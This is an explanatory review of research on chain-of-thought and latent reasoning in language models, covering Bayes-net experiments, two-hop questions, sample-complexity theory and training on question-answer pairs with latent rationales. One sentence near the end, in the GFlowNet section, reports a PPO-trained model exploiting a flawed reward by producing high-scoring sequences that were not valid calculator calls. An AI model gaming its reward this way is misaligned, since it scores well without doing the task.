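To test trained networks, Prystawski's group used Bayes nets, which are probability models whose arrows show which variables directly influence others. Each net had 100 variables with values 0 and 1 and 100 randomly placed arrows. The researchers generated 100 nets and kept the ten with the strongest dependencies among the pairs they planned to test, because a network can predict weakly related variables well without learning how they are related.

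For each of these nets, the researchers trained a transformer with about 33 million parameters on a million samples. Each sample listed variables and their values, such as "X42=1", in random order. In local training data, each sample covered one variable and others within a randomly chosen distance of it in the net, with a fifth of them left out at random. The researchers also held out 25 pairs of strongly related variables that were not direct neighbours, so the two variables in a pair never appeared in the same sample.

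In one control condition, each sample contained nearly all the variables, but never both members of a held-out pair. In the other, the samples covered neighbourhoods from a different net, so the variables in a sample often had little influence on each other.

The researchers then had the model estimate the probability of one member of each held-out pair given the other, in three ways. In direct prediction, the model gave its estimate immediately. In scaffolded generation, it first filled in values for a chosen set of variables that linked the two. In free generation, it chose the intermediate variables itself and continued until it reached the target. For the last two methods, the researchers averaged over ten samples, because a single sample fixes one value for each intermediate variable. In the chain above, a single sample of B leads to an answer of 0.9 or 0.1, and only the average approaches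 0.82.

With local training data, scaffolded and free generation both gave significantly lower errors than direct prediction. Irrelevant intermediate variables did not help. Free generation was about as accurate as scaffolded generation, although the variables the model chose captured all of the influence between the pair only 70% of the time. With nearly complete samples, free generation had no substantial advantage over direct prediction. When the neighbourhoods came from the wrong net, the models did not learn reliable relationships that they could link together.

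The table shows mean squared differences for direct predictions. The ranges cover two ways of choosing the size of a neighbourhood.

| Training data | Difference from the truth, pairs seen together | Difference from the marginal probability, held-out pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Local neighbourhoods | 0.003–0.004 | 0.115–0.116 |
| Nearly all variables | 0.013 | 0.086 |
| Neighbourhoods from another net | 0.052–0.056 | 0.022–0.029 |

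The first column shows that models trained on local data hardly need intermediate steps for variables that they have seen together. The second column complicates the theory, because only the models trained on the wrong neighbourhoods stayed close to the marginal probabilities on held-out pairs. After training on the right neighbourhoods, even direct predictions were far from the marginals, so these models did not ignore the variable they had been given. The reasoning gap in this experiment therefore reflects direct answers that were less accurate but not mere guesses. Prystawski and colleagues also say that their theory does not explain why transformers tend towards marginal probabilities when they fail.

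Combining local data with intermediate steps also required less training. Free generation approached its final accuracy after about 200 million training tokens. A model trained on complete samples that included the held-out pairs needed about 650 million tokens before its direct predictions were equally accurate, though they continued to improve with further training. The experiment supports chains of thought as a data-efficient way to connect facts from different documents, but its variables had only two values, and each model had to learn only one fixed net.

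### Hidden quantities inferred from many documents

Other experiments show that models can combine scattered information without writing out any reasoning steps. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on statements of the distance or direction between a place called "City 50337" and various known cities. The place was Paris, but no document said so, and every known city was at least 2,000 kilometres away. Several distances together are enough to identify the place, although any one of them fits a circle of places on the globe.

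The researchers gave code names to five cities and trained models on about 5,000 statements of distances for each. When asked which city a code name stood for, the models named the right one 56% of the time. The researchers also asked about typical food, with dishes from neighbouring countries as the wrong options, and the models gave the right dish an average probability of 57%. To choose the dish, a model has to use the location it inferred from the distances.

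In other tasks, GPT-3.5 learned simple functions from pairs of inputs and outputs and could often define them in code, including functions with unusual constants such as x + 883. It was much worse at composing two functions it had learned separately, exceeding the baseline by only 6 percentage points. The models also learned the biases of coins from examples that each showed a single flip. Telling a 70% bias from an 80% one with 90% confidence takes at least 122 flips. The models' answers about bias were not very accurate, but they differed consistently enough that in 22 of 24 cases the researchers could tell which of the two coins a GPT-3.5 model had trained on.

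The models must have made this inference mostly during fine-tuning. They could not have done it by recalling a few training documents at test time and reasoning about them, because GPT-3.5 essentially failed on the cities and the coins when given up to 200 of the same documents in its prompt and no chain of thought. Unlike a document-level latent, the identity of City 50337 stays the same across thousands of documents, so a network can store an estimate of it in its weights and improve it with each document.

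This also explains why the result is compatible with the reasoning gap. Training on each statement about City 50337 rewards the network for representing the place as Paris, because the network already encodes roughly how far Paris is from other cities. But training on the documents in the chain example never rewards it for connecting A with C.

Treutlein and colleagues found that GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks where they compared the two, but they describe the ability to infer hidden structures from separate documents as unreliable, especially when the structures are complex. Their fine-tuning data also consisted entirely of relevant documents, most of which used a code name that marked the evidence as belonging together. In web text, the evidence would be mixed with much irrelevant material.

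### Two-hop questions without written steps

The question about France's capital is a two-hop question because answering it takes two facts in sequence. The entity that links the facts, here Paris, is the bridge entity. Early studies found that language models often failed to answer such questions when they had to answer immediately, even if they could answer both parts separately. Their successes were hard to interpret because a training document might have stated the combined fact.

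To rule this out, Balesni, Korbak and Evans taught four models, including GPT-4o, facts about fictional people in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024). For example, a model learned from separate documents that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. They created 693 such pairs of facts. For 450 of them, the training data also included the two-hop question and its answer, to teach the model to combine facts. They tested the models on the other 243.

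The models recalled the individual facts and usually combined them correctly when they could write out the steps. Without written steps, their accuracy was no better than chance. The researchers could measure the loss in only two models. In both, the loss on the right answer was about the same as on answers shuffled among the questions. The researchers also tried storing the first fact in lower layers than the second and adding a training loss that encouraged the model to represent the bridge entity internally, but neither helped.

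The models did better when both facts appeared in the same training document or in the prompt. The training-document result agrees with the Bayes-net experiments. If Russ and Showing occur together, the network can learn to predict one from the other directly.

Models could also combine a new fact with one from pretraining. After learning a fictional person's favourite programming language, Llama 3 8B could sometimes say who created that person's favourite language. Across 17 such datasets, it answered about 20% of two-hop questions correctly without written steps, and it knew about 65% of the real-world facts involved. No document could have contained these answers, which is strong evidence that a model can connect separately learned facts in a single forward pass.

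### Why the second step fails

Balesni and colleagues suggest that the network represents the bridge entity in the wrong form. When it learns that Russ is married to Hay, it learns an internal state that produces the word "Hay". When it learns where Hay was born, it starts from the state produced by reading "Hay". A two-hop question requires using the first step's output as the second step's input, and a chain of thought does this by writing the name down.

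In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch on invented facts. The training data contained every individual fact, but only some facts appeared in two-hop questions. The network learned to answer new questions if the second fact had already served as the second step of some training question, but it stayed near chance if that fact had appeared only on its own. In these failures, the lower layers identified the bridge entity, but the upper layers had not learned to look up the second fact, because when the network trained on that fact by itself, the lower layers found the answer and the upper layers only converted it into output.

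This could account for the contrast that Balesni's group left unexplained. A phrase like "the mild climate of the French capital" uses a fact about Paris without naming Paris, so pretraining probably trains networks to use well-known facts as the second step of an inference. The fictional birthplaces in the test had never been used this way. Locality in web text would then be a matter of degree, because some sentences connect facts usually found in separate documents.

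Zhang's group improved the results by running the same layers twice, so that the second pass could reuse the lookup learned for the first. The network then generalised to every kind of two-hop question they tested. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) found that ordinary transformers can learn to answer questions with up to four hops, but that the number of training questions they need grows exponentially with the number of hops.

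A network can answer a two-hop question correctly without going through the bridge entity. Lin, Chen and Xu (2025), in *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, added training examples in which the network only had to repeat each bridge entity. In the simplest setting, these examples were enough for networks to answer nearly all two-hop questions without training on any. Accuracy fell as the number of relations that the first step could use rose from one to nine.

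Their analysis shows that the networks had learned to associate the subject directly with the answer. Gradient descent favours weights that share structure between tasks, so a network that learns to connect a subject with Paris also connects it with some of what it associates with Paris, including the climate. Such a network predicts the right answer without inferring the bridge entity as a separate step. Balesni and colleagues report that a 2025 analysis of Claude 3.5 Haiku by Lindsey and colleagues found real two-step processing alongside shortcuts.

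### Results for newer models

*How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) measured the compositionality gap, which is how often a model gets a question wrong when it can answer every individual step. On four tasks, the gap fell from 72% for the smallest Llama 3 model (1 billion parameters) to 39% for the largest (405 billion), with no improvement between 70 billion and 405 billion. The gap was 18% for o4-mini, a reasoning model. *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) cites evidence that as models get larger, they become better at the first step but improve little at the second.

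Small recent models show the same pattern. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026), three models with between 1 and 1.7 billion parameters could answer almost every individual step in 20 two-hop chains, but only 11 to 14 of the combined questions. They often answered with the bridge entity, such as "Denmark" when asked for the capital of Hamlet's country.

Some of the failures on newly learned facts come from fine-tuning itself. Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, changed facts that models already knew and then asked questions that depended on those facts. For example, the models were taught that a person had become a citizen of Japan, then asked for the head of state of that person's country. Using their original knowledge, three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters answered 51% to 54% of such questions correctly. After ordinary fine-tuning, they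 answered only about 30% correctly, although they could state the new facts almost perfectly.

In Qwen2.5-7B, one of the models, Shi compared the activations for the person's "country of citizenship" with those for the old and new countries. After fine-tuning, the citizenship activations were closer to those for the old country in 62% of cases. When Shi replaced them with the activations the original model produced on reading the new country's name, accuracy on fill-in-the-blank versions of the questions rose from 21–28% to about 55%, so the second step still worked when it received the right input. Shi then added a training loss that moves the activations towards the new entity, which raised accuracy to 62–71%, above the models' original level.

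This supports the explanation that Balesni's group proposed, at least for bridge entities that a model already knows. It also means that experiments that teach models facts through fine-tuning can underestimate how well models combine facts from pretraining.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can answer some four- or five-hop questions without written steps, even when one of the facts is fairly rare, whereas the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol managed about two or three hops. Few documents are likely to state the answer to a four- or five-hop question outright, so Astra is less likely to have memorised it than the answer to a two-hop question about famous people and places.

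## Answers published without their derivations

Both facts needed to answer a two-hop question appear somewhere in the training text, even if they never appear together. But a writer who publishes "17 × 24 = 408" may leave out the intermediate products, 340 and 68. Learning theorists have studied how many more examples and how much more computation learning requires when such steps are omitted.

*A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (Joshi, Vardi and colleagues, 2025) starts from an unknown rule f that reads a string of tokens and outputs the next one. Each output is added to the end of the string, and f then reads the longer string. After T steps, the last token is the answer, and the tokens f produced before it are the reasoning. The rule is the same at every step, as a language model uses the same weights for every token.

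The learner knows only that f belongs to some class of rules. Each training example contains a question and either all T tokens that f produced (visible chains) or only the answer (hidden chains). In both cases, the learner is tested on predicting the answers to new questions. The hidden steps are an unusually simple step-level latent variable. Because f is deterministic, each question has only one possible chain, and a learner that finds f can reconstruct it.

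### The number of examples

The number of examples the learner needs depends on how varied the class of rules is. For a finite class, one can count the rules. For infinite classes, the standard measure is the VC dimension (named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis), which is the largest number of inputs to which the rules can give every possible combination of yes and no. Suppose each rule outputs yes for all numbers above some threshold and no for the rest. Such rules can give either output for a single number, but none outputs yes for a smaller number and no for a larger one, so the VC dimension is 1.

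The Littlestone dimension measures how hard a class of rules is to learn from examples that arrive one at a time. It is the largest number of mistakes an adversary can force on the best possible learner, if the adversary chooses each input and some rule in the class fits all the outputs. It is infinite for thresholds on the real line, because the adversary can always ask about a number between the highest one labeled no and the lowest one labeled yes, and then declare the learner's prediction wrong.

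The table gives roughly how many examples are enough, according to Joshi and colleagues. It omits constants and the dependence on the desired accuracy.

| Property of the class | Hidden chains | Visible chains |
|---|---|---|
| It contains N rules | log N | log N |
| Its VC dimension is D | T × D | D × log T |
| Its Littlestone dimension is L | L × log T | L × log T |

If D is 100 and T is 1,000, hidden chains can require on the order of 100,000 examples, compared with about 1,000 for visible chains (taking the logarithm to base 2). Because the formulas drop constants, these figures show only the rough size of the gap. The researchers also proved a lower bound that includes constants. For some classes with these values of D and T, any method given fewer than 50,000 question-answer pairs will have at least one rule for which it gets a quarter or more of the questions wrong with probability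 at least 0.8.

If the Littlestone dimension is also 100, about 1,000 examples are enough even with hidden chains, which closes most of the gap. For finite classes, the length of the chain doesn't affect the number of examples needed. With 2^100 rules, about 1,450 question-answer pairs are enough for an error rate of at most 10% with 95% confidence, whether the chains have ten steps or ten million. This is because each rule produces only one mapping from questions to answers, so there are never more mappings than rules.

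### Why visible chains help

A visible chain provides T examples of the rule f. The first shows which token f outputs after the question, the second which token it outputs after the question and the first token, and so on. With m chains, the learner only has to consider how the rules behave on m × T known strings. By a standard result, a class with VC dimension D can behave in at most about (mT/D)^D different ways on these strings. The number of chains needed depends on the logarithm of this quantity, which grows with D × log T.

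With hidden chains, the learner doesn't know which intermediate strings f produced. If the tokens are bits, a question has up to 2^T possible continuations. Replacing m × T with m × 2^T in the calculation turns log T into T.

*Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran, 2026) gives a simple class in which hidden chains require this many examples. Each rule has its own infinite secret string of bits. If the text so far matches the start of the string, the rule outputs the string's next bit. Otherwise it outputs 0. Suppose T is 3 and the secret string begins with 000101.

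| Question | Chain | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0, 1 | 1 |
| 00 | 0, 1, 0 | 0 |
| 000 | 1, 0, 1 | 1 |

The three answers are the fourth, fifth and sixth bits of the secret string. Those bits could have been anything, so knowing two of the answers doesn't help with the third. But the chain for the question 000 contains all three answers. The VC dimension of this class is 1 for single tokens and T for final answers, however large T is.

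Learning with hidden chains does not always require so many examples. Hanneke and colleagues showed that the number of examples can grow at almost any rate between constant and linear in T. For one class, it grows with the square root of T, which is about 32 when T is 1,000. They also proved that no measure like the VC dimension can both identify every class with slower-than-linear growth and bound its growth rate.

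For visible chains, they removed the dependence on T, though their bound includes another factor that can be exponentially large in D. Li (2026) then removed this factor in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Learning Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought*. Up to a constant, learning to reproduce whole chains takes no more examples than learning to predict a single next token. When D is 100, the estimate for visible chains therefore falls from about 1,000 to about 100.

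*Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging* (Altabaa, Lafferty and Montasser, November 2026) achieves the same rate for binary tokens with a simple algorithm. The algorithm trains many predictors on random resamples of the chains and takes a majority vote. The number of predictors grows only logarithmically with T.

### How much a chain reveals

These bounds cover the worst case for a whole class, but some chains are more informative than others. In *CoT Information*, Altabaa, Montasser and Lafferty (2025) propose a measure of how much a chain helps the learner to rule out bad rules. They compare the true rule h* with every rival h that gives the wrong answer to more than a fraction ε of questions. For each rival, they calculate

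I(h*, h) = −log P(h gives the same chain and the same answer as h*)

The CoT information, I, is the smallest of these values, the value for the rival that is hardest to rule out. For a finite class of N rules, (log N + log(1/δ)) / I examples are enough to reduce the error to ε with probability 1 − δ.

Suppose a rival gives the wrong answer to 1% of questions but writes different steps for half of all questions. An answer alone rules it out 1% of the time, so I is about 0.01. A visible chain rules it out half the time, which raises I to −log 0.5, or 0.69. If no other rival is harder to rule out, a visible chain is as informative as about 70 question-answer pairs. A chain is no more informative than an answer if the steps are unrelated to the answers, but a single example is enough if each chain spells out the whole rule.

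The researchers tested the measure on finite automata, machines that change state with each symbol they read and then accept or reject the string. The chain listed these states. For strings of ten symbols, the theory predicted that chains would reduce the number of examples needed by a factor of about 600, and in simulations the factor was between 100 and 1,000. For a rule that computes each bit from a weighted sum of the previous eight, the predicted factor was 6 and the observed one about 5. The value of derivations therefore depends heavily on the problem. In the automata, most of the information was in the early part of the chain, so even an incomplete chain could be very useful.

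Chains can also make learning worse if no rule in the class can reproduce them. Suppose writers add personal remarks to their calculations, and every available rule gets these remarks wrong. All the rules then fail on every chain, so a learner who looks for the rule with the fewest incorrect chains has no basis for choosing one, even though the answers alone could have identified a good rule.

### Enough information but too much computation

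A learner may have enough examples to determine the rule but no practical way to find it. Joshi and colleagues demonstrate this with linear thresholds. Such a rule gives each of the last d bits a weight, adds the weights of the bits that are 1 to a constant, and outputs 1 if the total is at least zero. There are at most about 2^(d²) such rules, ignoring constant factors in the exponent, so about d² question-answer pairs are enough to learn one, however long the chain. For d = 100, that is on the order of 10,000 pairs.

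When the chains are visible, each token gives one inequality that the weights must satisfy. For example, if the last three bits are 1, 0 and 1 and the next bit is 1, then w₁ + w₃ + b must be at least zero. Linear programming can find weights that satisfy all the inequalities in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

When the chains are hidden, the learner can't determine which bits were 1 at the intermediate steps, or therefore which weights to add together. Joshi and colleagues proved that, if certain shallow circuits are hard to learn, no polynomial-time method can learn these rules from answers alone, even to a fixed error rate slightly below 50%. Repeated linear thresholds can simulate these circuits, so a fast method for learning the thresholds would also learn the circuits, and that would break RSA encryption.

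The assumption is widely used but unproved, and such assumptions can turn out to be false. The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic each announced in October 2026 that one of their AI models had disproved another such assumption, the exponential time hypothesis, on which hundreds of studies rely.

The same contrast between information and computation appears in learning computer programs. There are only about 2^S programs of S bits, so the number of examples needed to learn one depends on its length, not on how long it runs. But finding a short program that fits the answers is infeasible in general. Joshi and colleagues constructed a class of next-token rules that can carry out any program step by step, and that a learner can fit in polynomial time if its training examples include the steps. These rules have to look far back in the text, and the researchers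 show that attention arises naturally in constructing them.

### Derivations by different writers

The results so far assume that one rule produced all the chains. But on the web, one writer may calculate 17 × 24 as 340 + 68, and another as 17 × 25 − 17. *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (Joshi, Magen and colleagues, 2026) studies mixtures of chains from several rules, or thinkers, that always reach the same correct answer by different steps. It proves that linear thresholds, which are easy to learn from any one thinker's chains, can be intractable to learn from a mixture, again under cryptographic assumptions.

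A simplified version of one of their constructions shows why. Suppose that at most one of four tests succeeds for any question, and that the answer is yes if one does. If a thinker always writes the results in the same order, the chain is informative, because 0100 shows that the second test succeeded. Now suppose the data mixes chains from four thinkers who follow the same circular order, each starting at a different test. When the answer is yes, the 1 is equally likely to be in any of the four positions. When the answer is no, every thinker writes 0000. A learner could have generated these chains from the answers alone, so they provide no additional information.

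Sorting the chains by thinker would make the problem easy again, because the learner could use one thinker's chains and ignore the rest. But sorting doesn't help if the thinkers deal with different questions. In another construction, there are two thinkers, and each chain is labeled with its thinker's name. Each question goes to the thinker whose steps reveal nothing beyond the answer. The learner can then efficiently produce two candidate derivations for a new question, one of which is very likely to be right, but can't efficiently tell which.

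A learner that can ask for more data has an advantage that pretraining on a fixed collection lacks. It can request a small batch of chains from one thinker at a time, concentrate on the questions it still gets wrong, and combine the resulting predictors.

Web text resembles the unsorted mixture, since it contains derivations in many styles and rarely labels them by method. However, in the theorems the learner sees only one chain at a time, with nothing else by the same thinker. A textbook may contain fifty worked solutions by one author, so a network can infer the author's method from the first few and use it to predict the rest. The proofs also concern the hardest possible cases, and the researchers acknowledge that such results are often criticized for not reflecting difficulty in practice. The theorems do offer one explanation of why developers rewrite or filter correct solutions into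 a uniform style before training on them.

### What one forward pass can compute

In the theory of hidden chains, a learner that has found f can answer a new question by running f for T steps. A language model that has to answer immediately faces a separate limit, because some answers may take more sequential steps than one forward pass can perform.

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so a longer input gives it more to process in parallel but no more sequential steps. Under standard assumptions about numerical precision, one pass can solve only problems in the class TC⁰, which circuits of fixed depth can solve with a number of gates polynomial in the length of the input. Each token that the model writes and then reads back allows another pass.

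The survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) collects results on how much the written steps add. The results differ in the exact type of attention they cover.

| Written steps for an input of n tokens | What transformers can compute |
|---|---|
| None, or about log n | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About n | Any function computable in time proportional to n, but nothing that needs more than about n² |
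| Any polynomial in n | Exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time |
| Unlimited | Anything that a computer can compute |

*Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) credits the polynomial case to Merrill and Sabharwal. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) points out that the advantage of written steps depends on a widely believed but unproved conjecture. The conjecture is that TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹, a class of problems solvable by circuits whose depth may grow with the logarithm of the input length.

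He, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested the limit on small transformers in *Ceiling of a Task*. In the hardest task, each input token was one of 60 ways to rearrange five objects, and the model had to give the combined effect of the whole sequence. A chain recorded the running result after each rearrangement. Models trained with chains solved inputs of every length tested, from 8 to 128 tokens, but their accuracy fell to chance (1 in 60) when the researchers erased the chain. Models trained without chains solved only short inputs, though those with more layers could handle longer ones before they began to fail.

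The limit therefore applies to problems that keep getting longer. A deep network may well have enough layers for 17 × 24 or a four-hop question, but if it has to answer immediately, it cannot learn to solve much longer problems of this kind reliably, even from unlimited question-answer pairs.

He and colleagues also erased the chains of open-weight reasoning models on two sets of mathematics problems, MATH-500 and AIME. Accuracy fell by 52 to 82 percentage points. Shuffling the sentences of a chain did not reduce accuracy, but shuffling its tokens reduced it as much as erasing the chain did. This suggests that the models read their answers from the content of the chain. The results are weaker evidence about the limits of a single pass, because nobody knows the best accuracy one pass could achieve on these problems. The models had also learned to answer after writing a chain, so erasing the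 chain put them in an unfamiliar situation.

### Differences from pretraining

The basic learning theorems assume a deterministic rule, a target that belongs to the class of rules, and chains of a fixed length, but web text meets none of these assumptions.

Language models learn probabilities because different writers continue the same text in different ways. *Stochastic Autoregressive Learning* (Doron-Arad, Mehalel and Mossel, 2026) therefore replaces the deterministic rule with one that gives a probability for each next token. A visible chain then shows only one random draw at each step, and errors in the estimated probabilities can accumulate. For a chain of T steps, the paper's general bound requires an error of at most ε/T at each step to keep the final prediction's error within ε. With 1,000 steps and a final error of 0.01, that is 0.00001 per step. As a result, visible chains no longer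 guarantee that the number of examples needed is independent of T.

Visible chains can still have a large advantage. Doron-Arad and colleagues studied a random version of linear thresholds, in which the probability of a 1 rises smoothly with the weighted sum. For chains of d² steps, the number of examples needed grows roughly with d when the chains are visible and with d² when they are hidden. At d = 100, hidden chains require about a hundred times as many examples, ignoring constants and logarithms. A polynomial-time algorithm can learn from visible chains but not from answers alone, under a standard assumption about the difficulty of finding patterns in noisy data.

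Hidden random steps can make it hard to choose between two known rules. *A Theory of Online Learning with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) constructs a pair of rules for which a learner's total extra loss grows as 2^T when it sees only the answers. The total stays below a constant if the learner sees single next tokens instead. But the 2^T loss accumulates over about 4^T questions, so the average loss per question is about 2^−T.

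The second assumption is that some rule in the class answers every question correctly. The theorems assume the training answers are correct, but 30% of the writers in the first arithmetic example were guessing. No deterministic rule can match every answer in such a collection, because the same question appears with different answers.

The fixed length matters least, because Li's result for visible chains allows any stopping rule that eventually ends the chain, including stopping at an end-of-text token.

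Written derivations also rarely fit either of the two kinds of training data. A textbook may show some steps, skip the routine ones and leave others as an exercise. Joshi, Magen and their co-authors suggest modelling this with chains that are missing some tokens, but leave open when such chains are easy to learn from. Some methods infer the missing steps before or during training, but the inferred steps may differ from the ones the writer took.

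## Training on answers when the rationale is missing

Questions with correct answers are much easier to collect than questions with written-out solutions. Since 2022, researchers have fine-tuned language models on question-answer pairs by treating the missing solution, or rationale, as a latent variable. The model generates candidate rationales, and the known answer helps identify which are worth training on. The approach began with three methods from 2022 and 2023. Methods from 2025 and 2026 mostly changed how to sample and score the rationales.

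### The objective and its gradient

In this section x is a question, y its answer and z a rationale. Phan, Hoffman and colleagues (2023), in *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference*, maximised the average over all training pairs of

log p_θ(y | x) = log Σ_z p_θ(z | x) p(y | z, x)

They assumed that a rationale ends by stating its answer. The factor p(y | z, x) is then 1 if the stated answer is y and 0 otherwise, so it does not depend on the parameters θ.

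Training needs the gradient, the direction in which a small change to θ raises this quantity fastest. The gradient of a logarithm is the gradient of its argument divided by the argument:

∇ log p_θ(y | x) = Σ_z p(y | z, x) ∇p_θ(z | x) / p_θ(y | x)

By the same rule, ∇p_θ(z | x) equals p_θ(z | x) ∇ log p_θ(z | x). After this substitution, the factors in front of ∇ log p_θ(z | x) are p_θ(z | x) p(y | z, x) / p_θ(y | x), which is Bayes' rule for the posterior. Therefore

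∇ log p_θ(y | x) = Σ_z p_θ(z | x, y) ∇ log p_θ(z | x)

The best update makes each rationale more likely in proportion to its posterior probability given the question and the answer. But we cannot sample from this posterior directly, because a language model generates the rationale before the answer.

Suppose a model writes four rationales for 17 × 24, whose answer is 408.

| Rationale | Working | Stated answer |
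|---|---|---|
| A | 17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 68 | 408 |
| B | 17 × 20 = 350, 17 × 4 = 58 | 408 |
| C | 17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 58 | 398 |
| D | 17 × 20 = 340, and the 4 is forgotten | 340 |

Two rationales, A and B, reach the right answer, although B does so only because its two errors cancel. Let g_A be the gradient that makes A more likely, and g_B the gradient that makes B more likely. Based on these samples, A and B each have a posterior weight of one half, so the estimated gradient is ½g_A + ½g_B.

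### Summing over rationales and answering without one

The sum over rationales can differ greatly from the probability that the model gives to 408 when it has to answer immediately. The two are equal for the process that produced the data, but a network has only one forward pass to compute an immediate answer. In the example, the model might reach 408 half the time with a rationale and 20% of the time without one.

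Zhou and colleagues use separate symbols for the probability of giving an answer immediately and the probability of that answer summed over rationales in *Variational Reasoning for Language Models*. Ordinary training on "17 × 24 = 408" raises the first probability but doesn't necessarily improve the rationales. One can use the summed probability when answering by sampling many rationales and taking the most common answer, which Phan and colleagues interpret as an estimate of the most probable answer under the marginal distribution.

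### Filtering rationales by their answers

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, introduced a simple loop:

1. Show the model a few worked examples and have it write a rationale and an answer for every training question, always choosing the most probable next token.
2. Keep the rationales that reach the right answer.
3. For each question the model got wrong, add the right answer to the prompt as a hint and ask again. Keep the new rationale if it reaches the answer, but delete the hint from the training example.
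4. Fine-tune the original pretrained model on everything kept, then repeat the loop with the fine-tuned model as the writer.

After training with STaR, the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J scored 72.5% on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. It scored 68.8% when STaR was run without the hints in step 3, and 60.0% after fine-tuning on the answers alone. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it scored 10.7% with STaR and 5.8% after fine-tuning on the answers alone.

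The filter approximates a reinforcement learning objective, the expected share of right answers. This objective lacks the logarithm, and its gradient is

∇p_θ(y | x) = p_θ(y | x) ∇ log p_θ(y | x)

Each question's gradient is therefore multiplied by the model's current accuracy on it. In the example, this gives ¼g_A + ¼g_B, half the gradient of the log objective. Relative to the log objective, a question the model solves 90% of the time gets 90 times the weight of one it solves 1% of the time. Zhou and colleagues derived a similar bias for GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning method that scores each response relative to others for the same question. GRPO's weight is √(p / (1 − p)), where p is the accuracy, so the easy question gets about 30 times the weight of the hard one.

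The hints counteract this bias only if they produce usable rationales. On GSM8K, the final STaR model trained on just 28.7% of the questions, of which hints supplied only 0.5 percentage points.

### One rationale in memory

Phan's group designed TRICE to keep hard questions in the training data. It first stores one rationale for each question, which the model may write with the answer as a hint. Each time a question comes up, the current model writes a new rationale without a hint, which replaces the stored one only if it reaches the right answer. The model then trains on the stored rationale if it is correct.

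This is a Markov chain Monte Carlo method, which approximates a distribution through a sequence of random updates. The rule for accepting new rationales leaves the posterior unchanged, so if the stored rationale is a sample from the posterior, the updated one is too. A question that the model solves 1% of the time gets a new rationale only about once in 100 visits, but its stored rationale contributes a gradient on every visit. Because the model keeps changing, the stored rationale may be out of date, which introduces some bias.

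Suppose the model writes A, C, B and D on four successive visits and hardly changes between them. TRICE then trains on A, A, B and B, so the average gradient is ½g_A + ½g_B.

The full version also learns from failures by using a control variate, a term that averages zero but cancels some of the noise. TRICE subtracts β times the gradient of the newly written rationale. This doesn't change the average update, because the probabilities of all rationales always sum to one, so the gradients of their logarithms average to zero under the model. TRICE sets β to the success rate on other questions in the same batch. With β = 0.5, the four updates are

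- ½g_A after A
- g_A − ½g_C after C
- ½g_B after B
- g_B − ½g_D after D

The average is 0.375 (g_A + g_B) − 0.125 (g_C + g_D), so the failed rationales become less likely. As accuracy approaches 100%, β approaches 1 and the noise disappears.

The researchers tested TRICE on PaLM 2-M, a medium-sized Google model. They kept its weights fixed and trained only a sequence of input vectors placed before each question. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K and average accuracy over 27 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning problems.

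| Method | GSM8K | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Tuning on answers alone | 19.4% | 70.4% |
| STaR | 53.5% | 62.0% |
| Rejection sampling, four rationales per question | 77.9% | 64.6% |
| TRICE without control variate | 72.8% | 67.8% |
| TRICE with control variate | 74.7% | 72.8% |

By the end of training, TRICE had found a rationale that reached the right answer for 98.8% of the GSM8K training questions, compared with 80.2% for STaR. But rejection sampling, which averages the gradients of the successful rationales, did better on GSM8K, so the Markov chain does not always improve results. On BIG-Bench Hard, the advantage over tuning on answers alone was small and uneven. A model that almost never reaches the right answer has few successful rationales to learn from, and on one arithmetic task TRICE scored 2%, compared with 49% for answer-only tuning. When TRICE started from three human-written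 rationales instead of the model's own, it scored 59% on that task and 76.7% overall.

### Training a sampler for the posterior

TRICE depends on the model sampling a good rationale by chance. Hu and colleagues instead trained a language model to sample from the posterior over rationales, given the question and answer. They used a generative flow network (GFlowNet), which learns to produce each object with a probability proportional to its reward. The reward for a rationale is the original language model's probability of the question, rationale and answer in sequence. For a fixed question and answer, this is proportional to the posterior.

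If rationale A had twice the reward of an alternative, such as 17 × 25 − 17 = 408, a GFlowNet would learn to write A twice as often as the alternative. Standard reinforcement learning maximises reward, so it could learn to write only A.

The training loss compares pairs of possible stopping points in a rationale. If the sampler is correct, the probabilities of stopping after, for example, the fifth and ninth tokens have the same ratio as the rewards of the rationales cut off at those points. The loss is the squared difference between the logarithms of the two ratios, summed over all pairs. The rationale does not have to come from the current sampler, so the researchers could also train on stored ones.

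In one experiment, GPT-J solved addition and subtraction problems with a calculator that accepted only two numbers at a time. The training data contained 50 worked examples and 1,000 questions with only answers, each with three or four numbers. On new four-number problems, the GFlowNet method scored 75.4%, supervised fine-tuning on calculator sequences 19.6% and the reinforcement learning method PPO 13.7%. On five-number problems, the scores were 40.7%, 12.8% and 5.6%. The reward was flawed because the original model could not reliably distinguish good rationales from bad ones, and PPO found high-reward sequences that were not valid calculator calls. The GFlowNet method used the same reward but was less affected because it sampled a wider range of sequences.

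A sampler that sees only the question can also write rationales for new questions. When trained on 20 film reviews labelled as objective or subjective, one such sampler reached 81.1% accuracy, compared with 69.1% for supervised fine-tuning. With 50 examples, supervised fine-tuning was slightly better, at 89.7% compared with 87.7%.

### Replacing the checker with a probability

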